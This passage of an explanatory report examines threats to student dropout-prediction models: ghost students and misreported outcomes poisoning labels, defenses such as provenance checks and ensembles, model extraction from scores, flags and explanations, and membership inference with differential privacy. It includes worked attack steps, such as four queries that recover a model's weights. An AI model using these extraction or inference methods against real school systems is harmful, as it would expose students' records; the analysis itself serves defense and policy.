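
Suppose 1,000 real students take their first online course and 200 of them fail. If 100 undetected ghosts also enroll and fail, the recorded failure rate rises from 20% to 27%. A model with a cutoff of 25% whose only feature was "new online student" would go from flagging none of these students to flagging all of them. Ghosts make real students look more likely to fail than they are, unlike the false labels in the invented district, which hid students at risk. Ghosts could also make the model look more accurate in testing, because every flag on a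 ghost counts as correct.

California's community colleges, which admit almost anyone who applies, have published the most figures. State officials suspected fraud in about 20% of applications in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in the spring of 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). The problem has eased since. In the Sacramento area's Los Rios district, the share of local applications suspected of fraud fell from 64% in early 2025 to about 12% in the spring of 2026. Colleges across the state reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid to fraud that spring, compared with nearly $5.6 million from January to March 2025. Burke and Willis (2026) reported in May that thieves were still taking hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.

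On October 29, 2026, federal prosecutors announced the first charges in a national investigation, against five people accused of schemes worth a combined $2.9 million. The investigation covers more than 40 cases, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026).

Most fake applications, however, never become training records, because colleges reject them before classes start. Figures for the fakes that get further are less complete. A California finance official said that many thousands a year reach enrollment, GovTech reported. The president of Santiago Canyon College told Fortune (2025) that the college had dropped more than 10,000 enrollments belonging to thousands of people who were not really students. According to ABC30's *Ghost Students*, a 50-seat online class at one Bay Area college filled within minutes and another 100 names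 joined the waiting list, but only six were real students.

Whether these fake students reach a model depends on when the college removes them and which records the model is trained on. According to RAND's *Lost but Not Forgotten*, states do not require colleges to track students who leave before the census date, when enrollment is officially counted. A ghost removed in the first week may therefore never appear in the official data. Its clicks could remain in the course platform's logs, however, and some colleges encourage staff to use early alert systems in those weeks. Other ghosts stay enrolled longer by submitting homework so that the college won't drop them before the aid arrives, as Fortune (2025) reported. A model trained on their records would underestimate how strongly handing in early work predicts that a real student will do well.

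*Ghost Students Are Real* (2026), published by URMIA, an association of university risk managers, lists distorted enrollment reports and planning based on inaccurate data among the harms of ghost students. It is reasonable to infer that their records also damage risk predictors, but nobody appears to have measured this. A college could begin to measure it by retraining its model without the records it now knows to be fake and counting how many real students' flags change.

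### Do slow labels put attackers off?

A ninth-grade model seems a poor target for poisoning. A false attendance record from 2026 enters the training data only in 2029, when it will mostly affect other people's children. An outsider who wants money has even less reason to poison the model, since the result would be slightly worse tutoring lists three years later.

This is a good argument about features but not about labels, because the district trains its model each fall on labels that schools entered that summer. A false label can therefore change students' scores within months.

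A school that misreports outcomes doesn't have to care about the model, because it benefits from a higher graduation rate when the figures come out, whatever happens to the predictor afterward. Khalil and colleagues suggest that a wish to influence funding or competitive standing could make label flipping more attractive in education than attempts to identify students in the training data. They do not describe a school that acted on this motive.

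The incentives can also conflict. Where predicted risk brings a school extra money, as in Nevada, falsely recording students as graduates could lower the predicted risk of the school's current students and so reduce its funding. A principal who knew how the scores worked would have to weigh the better graduation rate against that loss.

An outsider seems unlikely to poison a dropout model deliberately. Misreported outcomes are a more credible source of bad labels, because the people who misreport them benefit immediately and already have access. How often misreporting happens, and how much it changes any real school's risk scores, is unknown.

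### Checking where the records came from

Provenance checks establish where each training record came from, who has changed it since, and what evidence supports it. For a student listed as a transfer, the district could require evidence that the new school requested the student's records. It could also save a dated copy of the labels each summer and investigate any later changes.

Simple comparisons between schools would also help. Spreading 200 false labels across the district lowers the recorded non-graduation rate from 10% to 8%, which is easy to overlook. If all 200 are in one school of 1,000 students, that school's rate drops from 25% to 5%. The concentrated attack does more harm to the ranking but is much easier to spot if someone checks each school separately. A real improvement could also cause a sudden drop, so a drop is only a reason to inspect the files.

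Provenance can confirm who made an entry, but not whether the entry is true. For example, if a principal with the authority to approve transfers approves a false one, its history may still be complete and orderly.

A basic provenance check for colleges is to confirm that each student exists. California's community colleges made digital identity verification, previously optional, mandatory for applicants on August 11, 2026, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (2026). Verification won't stop every fake student. One suspected fraudster in San Diego appeared on a video call with a valid-looking ID that matched the face on the screen, CalMatters reported, but the same student's logins jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. Colleges also can't count the fake students they fail to detect.

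Strict checks can also remove real people. The California State Auditor is examining whether anti-fraud tools could deny admission to legitimate students. If they do, those students will also be missing from the data colleges use to train future models.

### Splitting the training data

An ensemble defense divides the training records into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by voting. Anisetti and colleagues found that this protected random forests well against scattered false labels. With 35% of the labels flipped in the malware data, a single forest's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 76.3%, while an ensemble of 21 forests fell from 97.1% to 96.2%. On clean data, the ensemble is slightly less accurate than a single forest because each of its forests learns from fewer records. The gap was nearly four percentage points on the smaller molecule dataset.

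Bena and colleagues tried to improve on random division by estimating which records were suspicious and sending them all to one model, so that they could affect only one vote. In the spam data, a version that knew exactly which records were false raised average recall from 0.80 to 0.85, while a realistic version that had to estimate this raised it by about 0.02. In the molecule data, even the version with perfect knowledge had a recall of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary model with no defense. The false labels there were concentrated among similar records, so isolating them left the other models with too few examples of that kind.

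False labels from one school could easily be clustered in the same way. Dividing the records at random would not help much either, since every group would include some of the tampered school's records and every model would learn the same false pattern. The district could train one model per school to limit a dishonest school to one vote, but a small school may have only a handful of non-graduates to learn from.

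### Proving how much poison a model can withstand

Ensembles can also guarantee that a limited number of false records will not change a prediction. If each model is trained on a separate group of records, one false record can change at most one vote. When all 21 models in an ensemble agree about a student, ten false records cannot overturn the majority. To guarantee the same result against 200 false labels, the district would need at least 401 models in full agreement. Each model would then have only about 25 of the 10,000 students, including two or three who did not graduate, which is too few to train a useful predictor.

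Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, approach the question from the side of one person. They look for the fewest training labels that someone would have to change before a linear model, a family that includes logistic regression, could fit the altered labels and also give that person the desired result. They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. Their program therefore calculates an upper and a lower limit:

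- For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the person's record with the desired label, trains a model, and counts the original labels that this model gets wrong.
- For the lower limit, it splits the data into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers.

In one example, changing two training labels was enough to make a model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. A census dataset with about 80,000 training records is closer in form to school data. For that dataset, the upper limit on the number of label changes needed to alter a prediction averaged about 2,500, or 3% of the labels.

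A district that wants reassurance needs the lower limit, because a targeted attack would require at least that many false labels. In the census data, the lower limit was zero for about 85% of the people tested, so the calculation guaranteed no protection for them.

The count is also a poor measure of security when outcomes are hard to predict, because it includes every training label that the model would get wrong anyway. If the best possible linear model misclassified 900 of the district's 10,000 students, the count for any student would be at least 900, even if a few well-chosen false labels could change that student's flag.

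Gupta and colleagues suggest a more modest use for their method, helping people contest a decision. The method lists the labels that would have to change for the result to change, and a person could check whether any of them is false. A family would struggle to check other students' graduation records, but district staff could do it, starting with the lists for students just below the cutoff.

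## Stealing or copying the model

The invented district's model learned just four numbers from 10,000 past students: −4, 0.10, 1.2 and 0.8. These are the model's *weights*, the values, set during training, that turn a student's features into a score. Anyone who has the weights and knows which features they belong to can score students exactly as the district does.

### Weights, and models that keep student records

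Most predictors have more weights than this. A decision tree consists of split rules, such as "more than 15 absences", and a value at the end of each branch. The GRAD score from Infinite Campus, an American supplier of student information systems, is the median prediction of 11 to 25 models, each a series of small trees. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which uses about 70 facts about a student for each of two years, plus averages for the student's school, district and ZIP code. A neural network's weights are large arrays of numbers. Even a small network trained on census data in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had 2,225 weights.

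These weights summarize the training records, but some models keep the records themselves. To score a student, a nearest-neighbor model looks up the past students with the most similar records and counts how many failed to graduate on time. A support vector machine that draws a curved boundary between two groups keeps the training examples that determine the boundary. Some recent neural networks for tables, such as TabPFN, use the training rows whenever they make a prediction, so a working installation has to hold those rows or a processed copy. Anyone who steals one of these models also gets student data, even if the names have been removed.

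A thief can sometimes recover data stored in a model without having the model file. Tramèr and colleagues built a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, queried it, and recovered recognizable versions of the images by solving 50,000 equations. They used an uncommon type of model and assumed that the attacker knew how many images it stored.

An ordinary model can also be stored with student data. According to a public guide to its code, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) saves its finished models in the same file as a validation data set, which holds students' features and outcomes. A thief who took that file for the model weights would get those records too.

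### Three different thefts

It is easy to run together three events that need separate defenses:

- *Copying the file* gives the thief the exact model. The thief needs access to the server, a backup or a vendor's laptop. Encryption and tighter permissions help, as does removing student records before saving the model.
- *Rebuilding the model from its answers*, or model extraction, requires only scores and the features behind them. Encrypting the file does nothing to prevent it.
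- *Stealing the student database*, as in the PowerSchool breach, yields records but no weights. A thief who trained a model on them would have to guess how the district counted half-days and summer courses.

Researchers have also attacked the computer that runs the model. *TrEEStealer* (2026) extracts decision trees from traces that the calculation leaves in the hardware, and *BarkBeetle* (2025) extracts them by causing hardware faults. These methods matter most where a model runs in a protected part of the processor. On a typical district server, an attacker with that much access could probably just copy the model file.

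### Four queries

Suppose the invented district offers a web page where staff can type in any combination of features and get an exact probability. An attacker enters four made-up students and converts each probability back to log-odds.

| Made-up student | Score | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absences, failures or suspension | 0.017986 | −4.0 | The intercept is −4 |
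| 10 absences only | 0.047426 | −3.0 | Ten absences add 1.0, so each adds 0.10 |
| One failed course only | 0.057324 | −2.8 | A failed course adds 1.2 |
| A suspension only | 0.039166 | −3.2 | A suspension adds 0.8 |

The attacker now has the whole model. There were four unknown numbers, and each query supplied one equation.

Most research on model extraction goes back to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can copy any logistic regression with two outcomes. A model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, however many records it was trained on. Their test models took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. They also extracted a model they had trained themselves on Amazon's commercial prediction service. This took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. Many of the queries were used to work out how Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges.

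### Rounding, colors and query limits

Rounding the scores to whole percentages gives limited protection. The four queries in the table then return 2%, 5%, 6% and 4%, and the attacker's estimate for a suspension is 0.71 instead of 0.8. But a careful attacker would choose students with scores nearer 50%, where a rounding error changes the log-odds least. A student with 40 absences gets 50%, and one with 30 absences gets 27%. A student with 40 absences and a failed course gets 77%, and one with 40 absences and a suspension gets 69%. Solving the equations for these students gives an intercept of −3.98 and weights of 0.099 per absence, 1.21 for a failed course and 0.80 for a suspension, which are close enough to the true values for almost any purpose.

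Tramèr and colleagues found something similar in models with more than two outcomes. Rounding the confidence values to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that saw only the predicted category. Rounding protected most of the decision trees they tested more effectively, because their attack on trees used the exact confidence value to tell one branch from another.

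If the district hides the number and shows only the flag, the attacker can make up a student with no failed courses or suspension and search for how many absences trigger the flag. Halving the range each time finds the answer, 30, in at most eight queries. The same search gives 18 absences for a student with one failed course and 22 for a suspended student. A failed course therefore counts as much as 12 absences and a suspension as much as 8, so the attacker can write the rule without logarithms: the district flags a student if absences, plus 12 per failed course, plus 8 for a suspension, reach 30. The three searches take at most 24 queries in total, and the rule matches every flag the district would issue.

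The flags don't reveal the probabilities, because the attacker can't tell whether the cutoff is 25% or 60%. Colored bands can reveal them. Suppose the dashboard turns yellow at 10% and red at 25%, and the help page lists these cutoffs. The cutoffs are 1.10 apart in log-odds, so if yellow starts at 19 absences and red at 30, each of the 11 absences between them adds 0.10.

The flag-only attack takes more queries on real models. Tramèr and colleagues used it on linear models with more features, many of them not whole numbers, and needed about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. Small neural networks took over 100,000 queries to reach 99% agreement. A daily limit of a few hundred queries would seriously hinder attacks of this size, but no practical limit would prevent an attack that needs only four queries.

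Differential privacy limits how much one student's record can affect the model, but it does not hide the model's weights. In an extreme example from Tramèr and colleagues, a training method ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This protects the training records perfectly, yet anyone can recover the weights.

### A dashboard that scores only real students

An early warning dashboard usually shows a counselor only the scores of real students, based on their existing records, and has no way to enter made-up students.

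This gives little protection if the scores are exact. Any four students will do, as long as their records vary enough to separate the effects of the three features. If nobody on the counselor's list has a suspension, the counselor can't work out the 0.8 weight for suspensions. The counselor also has to know the features exactly as the district calculates them, since counting a half-day differently would give the wrong weights. A fifth student's score would reveal that mistake if it didn't fit the equations.

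Having only real students to learn from limits the counselor much more if the dashboard shows only flags. To find the boundary at 30 absences, the counselor needs one student with 29 and another with 30, neither with a failed course or suspension. Christie and colleagues cite a national average of 430 students per counselor, and a list of that size may well include no such pair, which would leave the counselor with an approximate rule.

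Frequent updates make the model easier to copy. Infinite Campus recalculates scores every day, so a staff member can compare a student's score before and after a single absence. Wisconsin's DEWS produced two predictions a year, according to Christie and colleagues, which gave an observer far fewer comparisons. An attendance clerk could get more scores to compare by editing a real student's absences, but each edit would leave an entry in the log and might change whether that student got help.

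### Explanations that help a copier

An explanation of a student's score may reveal more about the model than the score does. Counselors want these explanations, and Infinite Campus's customers asked for them so often that the company added "room for improvement" scores. These show how much a student's risk would fall if, for example, attendance became exemplary and everything else stayed the same.

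In the invented district, such a feature would make the model much easier to copy. The ninth-grader with 12 absences and one failed course has log-odds of −1.6. With no absences the score would be 0.057, or −2.8 in log-odds, so 12 absences add 1.2 and each adds 0.10. The same comparison for courses shows that one failure also adds 1.2. Subtracting both from −1.6 leaves −4. The counselor now has three of the four weights from one real student, without having to make up any records. The real GRAD score is harder to copy because it comes from many trees and the company then rescales it to a range of 50 to 150.

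Trees are vulnerable to a similar kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to a record that would change the prediction. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals to copy trees exactly:

1. Query a student in the middle of the range of possible records, and ask for the nearest record with a different prediction.
2. The answer lies on one of the model's split rules, so divide the range there.
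3. Repeat within each part. When a part contains no record with a different prediction, everyone in it gets the same result.

Copying a forest of 100 trees trained on criminal-justice data with five features took about 130 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every possible input. The attack also worked on single trees trained on the records of 395 students. But it needs a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual and lets the user choose where to look for it. Few real explanation services do both, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

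Magara and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two common explanation tools that rank the features that mattered most for a prediction. They attacked five kinds of model, including logistic regression and random forests, on six tables of data, none of them about student outcomes. An attacker who used the rankings to choose which features to vary did no better on average than one who chose at random. LIME also reports the range that a feature's value falls in, such as "between 5 and 11 absences", and knowing the ends of these ranges made copies up to 41 percentage points more accurate. Withholding the ranges was a poor defense because their ends are, by default, the quartiles of the data, which attackers could estimate from a few records of their own.

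The final version of Magara and colleagues' attack used no explanations and produced copies that agreed with the original on about 80% of test cases. For logistic regression, agreement ranged from 78% to 98%. That range understates the risk to those models, because the researchers trained their copies on the original's answers, whereas an attacker with exact probabilities could have solved for the weights.

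These results seem to contradict *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review which found that explanations let attackers copy models with fewer queries. The type of explanation probably accounts for the difference. The review includes counterfactuals, which show where a prediction changes, while a ranking shows only that, for example, attendance mattered more than grades. A district could therefore show a counselor the main reasons for a flag with little risk to the model's secrecy, but exact contributions or "what if" scores would reveal much more.

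Staff also have an advantage over outsiders because they can see real student records. *TabKD* (2026) notes that methods for copying image models without real data may not work well on tabular data, where features have mixed types and the model is often a set of decision trees.

### What a thief would gain

Someone with a copy of the model can work out how far each student is from the cutoff and what would move the student across it. People already know that absences and failed courses raise the risk, but the weights also reveal the exact thresholds. For example, a student with one failed course is no longer flagged once their recorded absences drop to 17, which is useful to anyone who can delete an absence from the record.

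A copy also makes it easier to learn about the training data, for instance through membership inference, because the thief can test the copy as often as needed without anyone noticing. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing 40 people's faces from a face-recognition model would take about 800,000 online queries, but they did it with about 41,000 by copying the model first.

The district's three-feature formula has little commercial value. A vendor's model is worth more to a competitor, though Christie and colleagues say that the quality of such models depends chiefly on the data available for training, and they trained theirs on 6.4 million student-years. A stolen copy would also go out of date as the vendor retrained its model.

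Some people might want a copy to prove that the model is biased. If a predictor used each student's school as a feature, a parent or journalist with a copy could score two otherwise identical students from different schools and compare the results. The copy's predictions would have to match the original's very closely. *BarkBeetle* distinguishes copies that match the original on every input from those that match it closely and those that are only as accurate at the task. A copy that is as accurate as the original can make different mistakes, so its score for a student doesn't prove how the original would score them. Even if a copy agreed with the original 90% of the time, the disagreements could be concentrated in the small group that the journalist cares about.

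None of this research describes the theft of a model from a school or its vendor, and it is unclear whether one has ever happened. Copying the model file might show up in server logs, but a counselor who worked out the formula from scores on the screen would leave no sign beyond normal use of the dashboard.

### Should the model be secret?

The security argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. People who know the weights can work out which changes to a record would add or remove a flag.
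2. Some of them would make those changes, or persuade someone else to.
3. Secrecy keeps the weights from those people.
4. The manipulation it prevents would do more harm than the secrecy does.

Knowing the weights almost certainly helps someone change a prediction, at least for students near the cutoff. It is less certain that people would act on this knowledge. A parent might send a late absence note to get a child below the cutoff, but might equally want the child flagged to get tutoring.

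The claim that secrecy works is the weakest of the four. Many of the staff who can change records can also see the scores, and if the formula is simple, they can work it out from a few scores. Secrecy works better against parents and students, but they have much less power to alter a record. It also works better when the model is complicated and its dashboard shows only broad bands.

Secrecy also makes it harder for families to find errors. Suppose the dashboard shows a score of 0.40 for the ninth-grader. With the published formula, the family can calculate that 12 absences and one failed course should give 0.17. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds, the amount another 12 absences would add, which suggests that a faulty export has counted every absence twice. Without the formula, the family can say the score seems wrong but can't prove it. Disclosure also lets the public debate whether a suspension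 should add 0.8 at all.

For a formula as simple as the district's, publishing the weights seems better than having an independent auditor inspect the model in confidence. An auditor could judge the weight on suspensions and might catch a faulty export, but would be unlikely to know that a particular student was in class on a day marked absent. If a model contains student records, publishing the file would expose the students, but its owner could still publish the features, the rules for calculating them, the cutoff and the error rates.

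Vendors also have a commercial argument for secrecy, since there would be less reason to build a model if competitors could copy it for free. This argument supports withholding the weights more than withholding the method. Infinite Campus described its model's features, training and accuracy publicly without releasing the weights. Nevada's dispute over an undisclosed algorithm concerns the Infinite Campus score.

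### Wisconsin's disclosures

Wisconsin has revealed a lot about its DEWS model without releasing the model itself. Knowles's *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015) describes the method behind DEWS, which then covered more than 225,000 students. The core software, *jknowles/EWStools* (2019), is public under a license that allows anyone to use and modify it.

The guide to the DEWS code discloses more. The state tried about 30 algorithms, chose among them partly by dividing each one's AUC by the square root of its running time, and combined the best. The features included the share of a student's schoolmates in the same grade who were economically disadvantaged and the share who had been suspended. A student's risk score could therefore depend on other children's circumstances. A family could hardly have guessed this and might reasonably want to challenge it.

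None of this contains the fitted weights. An outsider could run the software but would need Wisconsin's student records to reproduce the model. The dashboard would not have been much help in extracting the model either, because schools saw students sorted into high, moderate and low risk.

In October 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked the state for validation studies, contracts and lists of data fields (*Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, 2021). The Department of Public Instruction released records about DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness. It blacked out figures for groups of fewer than 20 students to protect their privacy, and blacked out the names of database fields and directory paths for IT security. The department did not argue in its letter that the records would help people manipulate scores. Feathers had not asked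 for the weights, so we don't know from this case whether the state would have released them.

Those redactions are a sensible limit on disclosure. A directory path helps an intruder find the files but doesn't help a parent understand a score, while a validation study helps the parent without helping the intruder find the files.

Wisconsin DPI's *Message from DPI* says the state stopped providing the dashboard data on October 12, 2023, and was evaluating the future of its early warning systems. The notice mentions no security problem. By then the method had been public for about eight years, and none of these documents reports that anyone used it to manipulate a score. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of them describes any attempt to look for manipulation.

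## What the model reveals about the students it was trained on

Publishing the invented district's formula would reveal four numbers that summarize the records of 10,000 students, and so very little about any one student. Other models retain far more detail, and someone who can query such a model may be able to learn about individual students in its training data.

### Inferences that depend on the training data

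*Membership inference* means working out whether a person's record was in the training data. *Attribute inference* means using the model to fill in a missing fact about someone in that data, such as whether a former student with known absences and grades was ever suspended.

*Model inversion* means working backward from a model's outputs to reconstruct the kind of input that produces them. In a face-recognition model, each category is one person, so the result can be a recognizable face. The district's model has only two outcomes, so inversion would produce a profile of a typical non-graduate, with many absences and some failed courses, rather than any individual student's record.

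An ordinary prediction can disclose information about a current student, which is easy to mistake for one of these attacks on the training data. Suppose a counselor knows that a ninth-grader has 12 absences and one failed course, and the dashboard shows a score of 0.31. The formula gives 0.17 without a suspension and 0.31 with one, so the counselor learns that the student was suspended. That information came from the student's own current record, which the district used to calculate the score. It did not come from the training data, which covers an earlier class.

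If an inference about a person would work just as well had the district never trained on their record, deleting that record from the training data does not protect them from it. *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy* (Liu, Shakya and colleagues, 2025) also notes that an analysis of similar people can still expose someone who never contributed data.

### The loss-based attack

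Models often fit their training records slightly better than new ones. The simplest membership attack uses that difference, which it measures with the *loss*, a measure of how wrong a prediction was. For the district's model, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data included a former student who had 18 absences and one failed course and did not graduate on time:

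1. The attacker obtains the student's features and outcome, perhaps from a leaked file.
2. The attacker enters the features into the model and gets a score of 0.27. This requires a page that accepts any record, or a stolen copy of the model, because the dashboard scores only current students.
3. The attacker calculates the loss, −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If the student had graduated, the model would have given that outcome a probability of 0.73, and the loss would be about 0.31.
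4. The attacker compares the loss with a threshold and guesses that the student was in the training data if the loss is lower.

Researchers often report the AUC of such an attack, which is the chance that it ranks a random training record as more likely to be a member than a random outside record. Here too, 0.5 is no better than guessing, but a higher AUC is worse for the students because it means the attack can better tell whose records were used in training.

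The attack would do badly against the district's formula. Training on a student's record moves the student's score by at most about 0.0004 on average, which is four weights divided by 10,000 records, so the loss depends almost entirely on how predictable the student's outcome was. A student with no absences, failures or suspension who did not graduate has a loss of about 4 whether or not the record was in the training data.

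A decision tree that keeps splitting until every branch holds one student gives each non-graduate in its training data a probability of 1 of not graduating, for a loss of zero. It is badly wrong about many students it was not trained on, so a loss of zero is a strong sign that a student was in the training data. Such a model is *overfitted*, meaning that it has learned the details of its training records at the expense of patterns that hold for new ones.

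### When membership is a secret

The attacker must already know the student's grades, attendance and outcome, and the attack adds only that the student was in the training data. In the invented district, this information has almost no value because the data cover the ninth-graders of 2022–23, and any former classmate already knows who was probably included. The same is true of a model trained on every pupil in a state.

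Membership in the training data reveals more if a college trains a model only on students who are on academic probation or receiving counseling, because anyone who learns that a student was in the data also learns about the probation or counseling. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical equivalent, a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Membership in that model's training data reveals that a person has cancer.

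The damage also depends on what the attacker already suspected. Suppose the model was trained on the 100 of a college's 1,000 students who received counseling, so the attacker starts with a 10% suspicion about any one student. If an attack correctly identifies 9.9% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9.9, raising the suspicion from 10% to about 52%. If the training data had included 990 of the 1,000 students, the same result would raise it only from 99% to 99.9%, so the attacker would learn little.

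A student's absence from the training data can occasionally reveal something too. The district can train only on students whose outcomes it knows, so a ninth-grader who moved away would be missing.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, the limit on how much one person's data can affect the trained model, requires some randomness in training. A training method *M* satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *T* of possible results:

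Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *T*]

Adding a student's record to the training data, or removing it, can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely. Many practical methods add a small number δ (delta), which *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes as the probability that the guarantee may fail. The figures below do not account for δ.

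By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a suspicion by the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true and that of seeing it if the suspicion is false. This ratio is at most e^ε, so no attack can multiply the odds by more than that. At an epsilon of 1, even odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
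|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These limits hold for any attacker, even one who knows every other record in the data. Most real attacks reveal far less than the limits allow, but at an epsilon of 10 the guarantee on its own rules out almost nothing. Liu, Shakya and colleagues repeat the common advice that values between 1 and 10 balance privacy and usefulness reasonably well. Near the top of that range, the advice depends on real attacks being much weaker than the limits allow.

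A student's privacy also depends on what the training method counts as one person's data. If it protects each course record separately at an epsilon of 1, a student who took two courses has an epsilon of 2, and a 50% suspicion can rise to 88%. Knolle and colleagues saw this effect in hospital data, where some patients with several records were more exposed than the single-record guarantee would have allowed.

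The differential privacy guarantee would not have kept the suspension secret from the counselor who saw the score of 0.31, because it protects the people in the training data and the counselor's inference came from a current record.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and at each step every record in a batch pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

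1. It calculates each record's pull separately.
2. It shortens, or "clips", any pull that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. It adds the pulls together, along with random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It adjusts the weights and repeats, keeping count of how much privacy all the steps have used up.

In the district's model, a record's pull is the prediction error multiplied by the student's features, with an extra 1 for the intercept. A student who graduated despite 60 absences, with no failed courses and no suspension, has a score of 0.88, so the error is large and the pull has a length of about 53. For a graduate with 12 absences and one failed course, whose score is 0.17, the length is about 2. In practice, a district would rescale the features first, which would narrow the gap. A limit of 1 reduces both pulls to a length of 1, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether either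 student was in the training data.

Clipping can make the model less accurate because it limits the influence of unusual students, who are often the ones from whom the model has most to learn. The noise reduces accuracy more when the dataset is small, since 10,000 records can outweigh noise that would swamp 100. A college that trains a model on its 100 counseling students therefore has the strongest reason to use differential privacy but will also lose the most accuracy. Liu, Shakya and colleagues warn that results can deteriorate badly with fewer than 50 records, a common size in education research.

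### Private training on two student datasets

In *Evaluating Private Training in Educational Prediction Beyond Utility and Privacy Audit*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack and the defense on public student data. Their main dataset has 32,593 student-course records from the Open University in Britain, which they used to predict whether a student would fail or withdraw. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without protection, then trained the network again with DP-SGD at three values of epsilon. They ran the loss-based attack on each model.

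They also compared the errors for men and women by taking the difference between the two groups in recall and false positive rate.

| Model | Prediction AUC | Attack AUC | Gender gap in recall | Gender gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no protection | 0.640 | 0.501 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Neural network, no protection | 0.661 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Neural network, epsilon 10 | 0.649 | 0.503 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
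| Neural network, epsilon 5 | 0.649 | 0.503 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| Neural network, epsilon 1 | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.045 | 0.064 |

The attack performed close to guessing even without protection, so the experiment can't show that DP-SGD stopped a leak. But at an epsilon of 1, DP-SGD lowered the prediction AUC by 0.017 and increased the gap in false positive rates between men and women sevenfold. Among 1,000 successful men and 1,000 successful women, one group would get about 64 more false alarms than the other, compared with 9 without DP-SGD. The measure subtracts the smaller rate from the larger, so it does not show which group got more.

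Plain logistic regression had a wider gap, 0.075, without any privacy protection, so the gap shouldn't be blamed on privacy alone. A college that chose logistic regression for its simplicity would have treated men and women less evenly than one that chose the network and trained it privately.

As epsilon fell, the network's AUC and both gaps moved toward the logistic regression's figures. The noise may have stopped the network from learning the finer patterns that set it apart from logistic regression, but Meng and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They flagged every student with a score above 0.5, and a college that flagged a fixed share of students might see different gaps.

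Their second dataset covers 4,424 students in higher education and is apparently the one Khalil and colleagues used to test label flipping. The attack AUC was again about 0.50 without protection. Setting epsilon to 1 lowered the prediction AUC from 0.952 to 0.919.

Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, included a student dropout dataset of the same size among the 33 they tested. They set the level of privacy with a different number, from which they could calculate the highest AUC any membership attack could achieve. Without protection, logistic regression had a prediction AUC of 0.884. This fell to 0.864 with enough noise to hold every attack to an AUC of about 0.61, and to 0.752 with enough to hold attacks to 0.51. Moderate protection therefore reduced predictive performance only slightly on these records,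 but near-perfect protection reduced it substantially. These figures leave out the privacy lost by rescaling the features, so the true reductions would be somewhat larger.

### Why one weak attack does not show safety

An attack AUC of 0.50 is an average over everyone in the data. If 10 of the district's 10,000 students were completely exposed, with an individual AUC of 1, and everyone else had an AUC of 0.5, the average would be 0.5005. A study like Meng and colleagues' could not detect this, and they say that their test is not a complete assessment of the risk.

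Stronger attacks use a separate baseline for each person. In a *likelihood-ratio attack*, the attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half with the target's record and half without, then checks which half the real model's output resembles more. Suppose a student unexpectedly failed to graduate, and the reference models give that student a loss of about 3.5 when trained with the record and 4.0 when trained without it. If the real model's loss is 3.5, the loss-based attack would treat that as high and wrongly guess that the student was not in the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack would guess correctly, because 3.5 matches the models trained with the record.

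Knolle and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on seven medical datasets, training 200 models on each. The average results were often close to guessing, but the attack was almost perfect for a few patients, even though the researchers had taken care to avoid overfitting. On a set of skin images, the share of patients with an individual AUC of 0.95 or more rose from zero with the smallest model to one in ten with the largest.

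The emergency-department data are the closest to school records because they form a table, with 64 features per visit. Compared with the data as a whole, the most exposed 1% of records had more than twice the share of patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and a 31% higher share of Black patients. Small groups tended to be more exposed, probably in part because a model has few similar records to learn from. A school might find the same with recent immigrants or students with a rare disability, but nobody seems to have run this test on student records.

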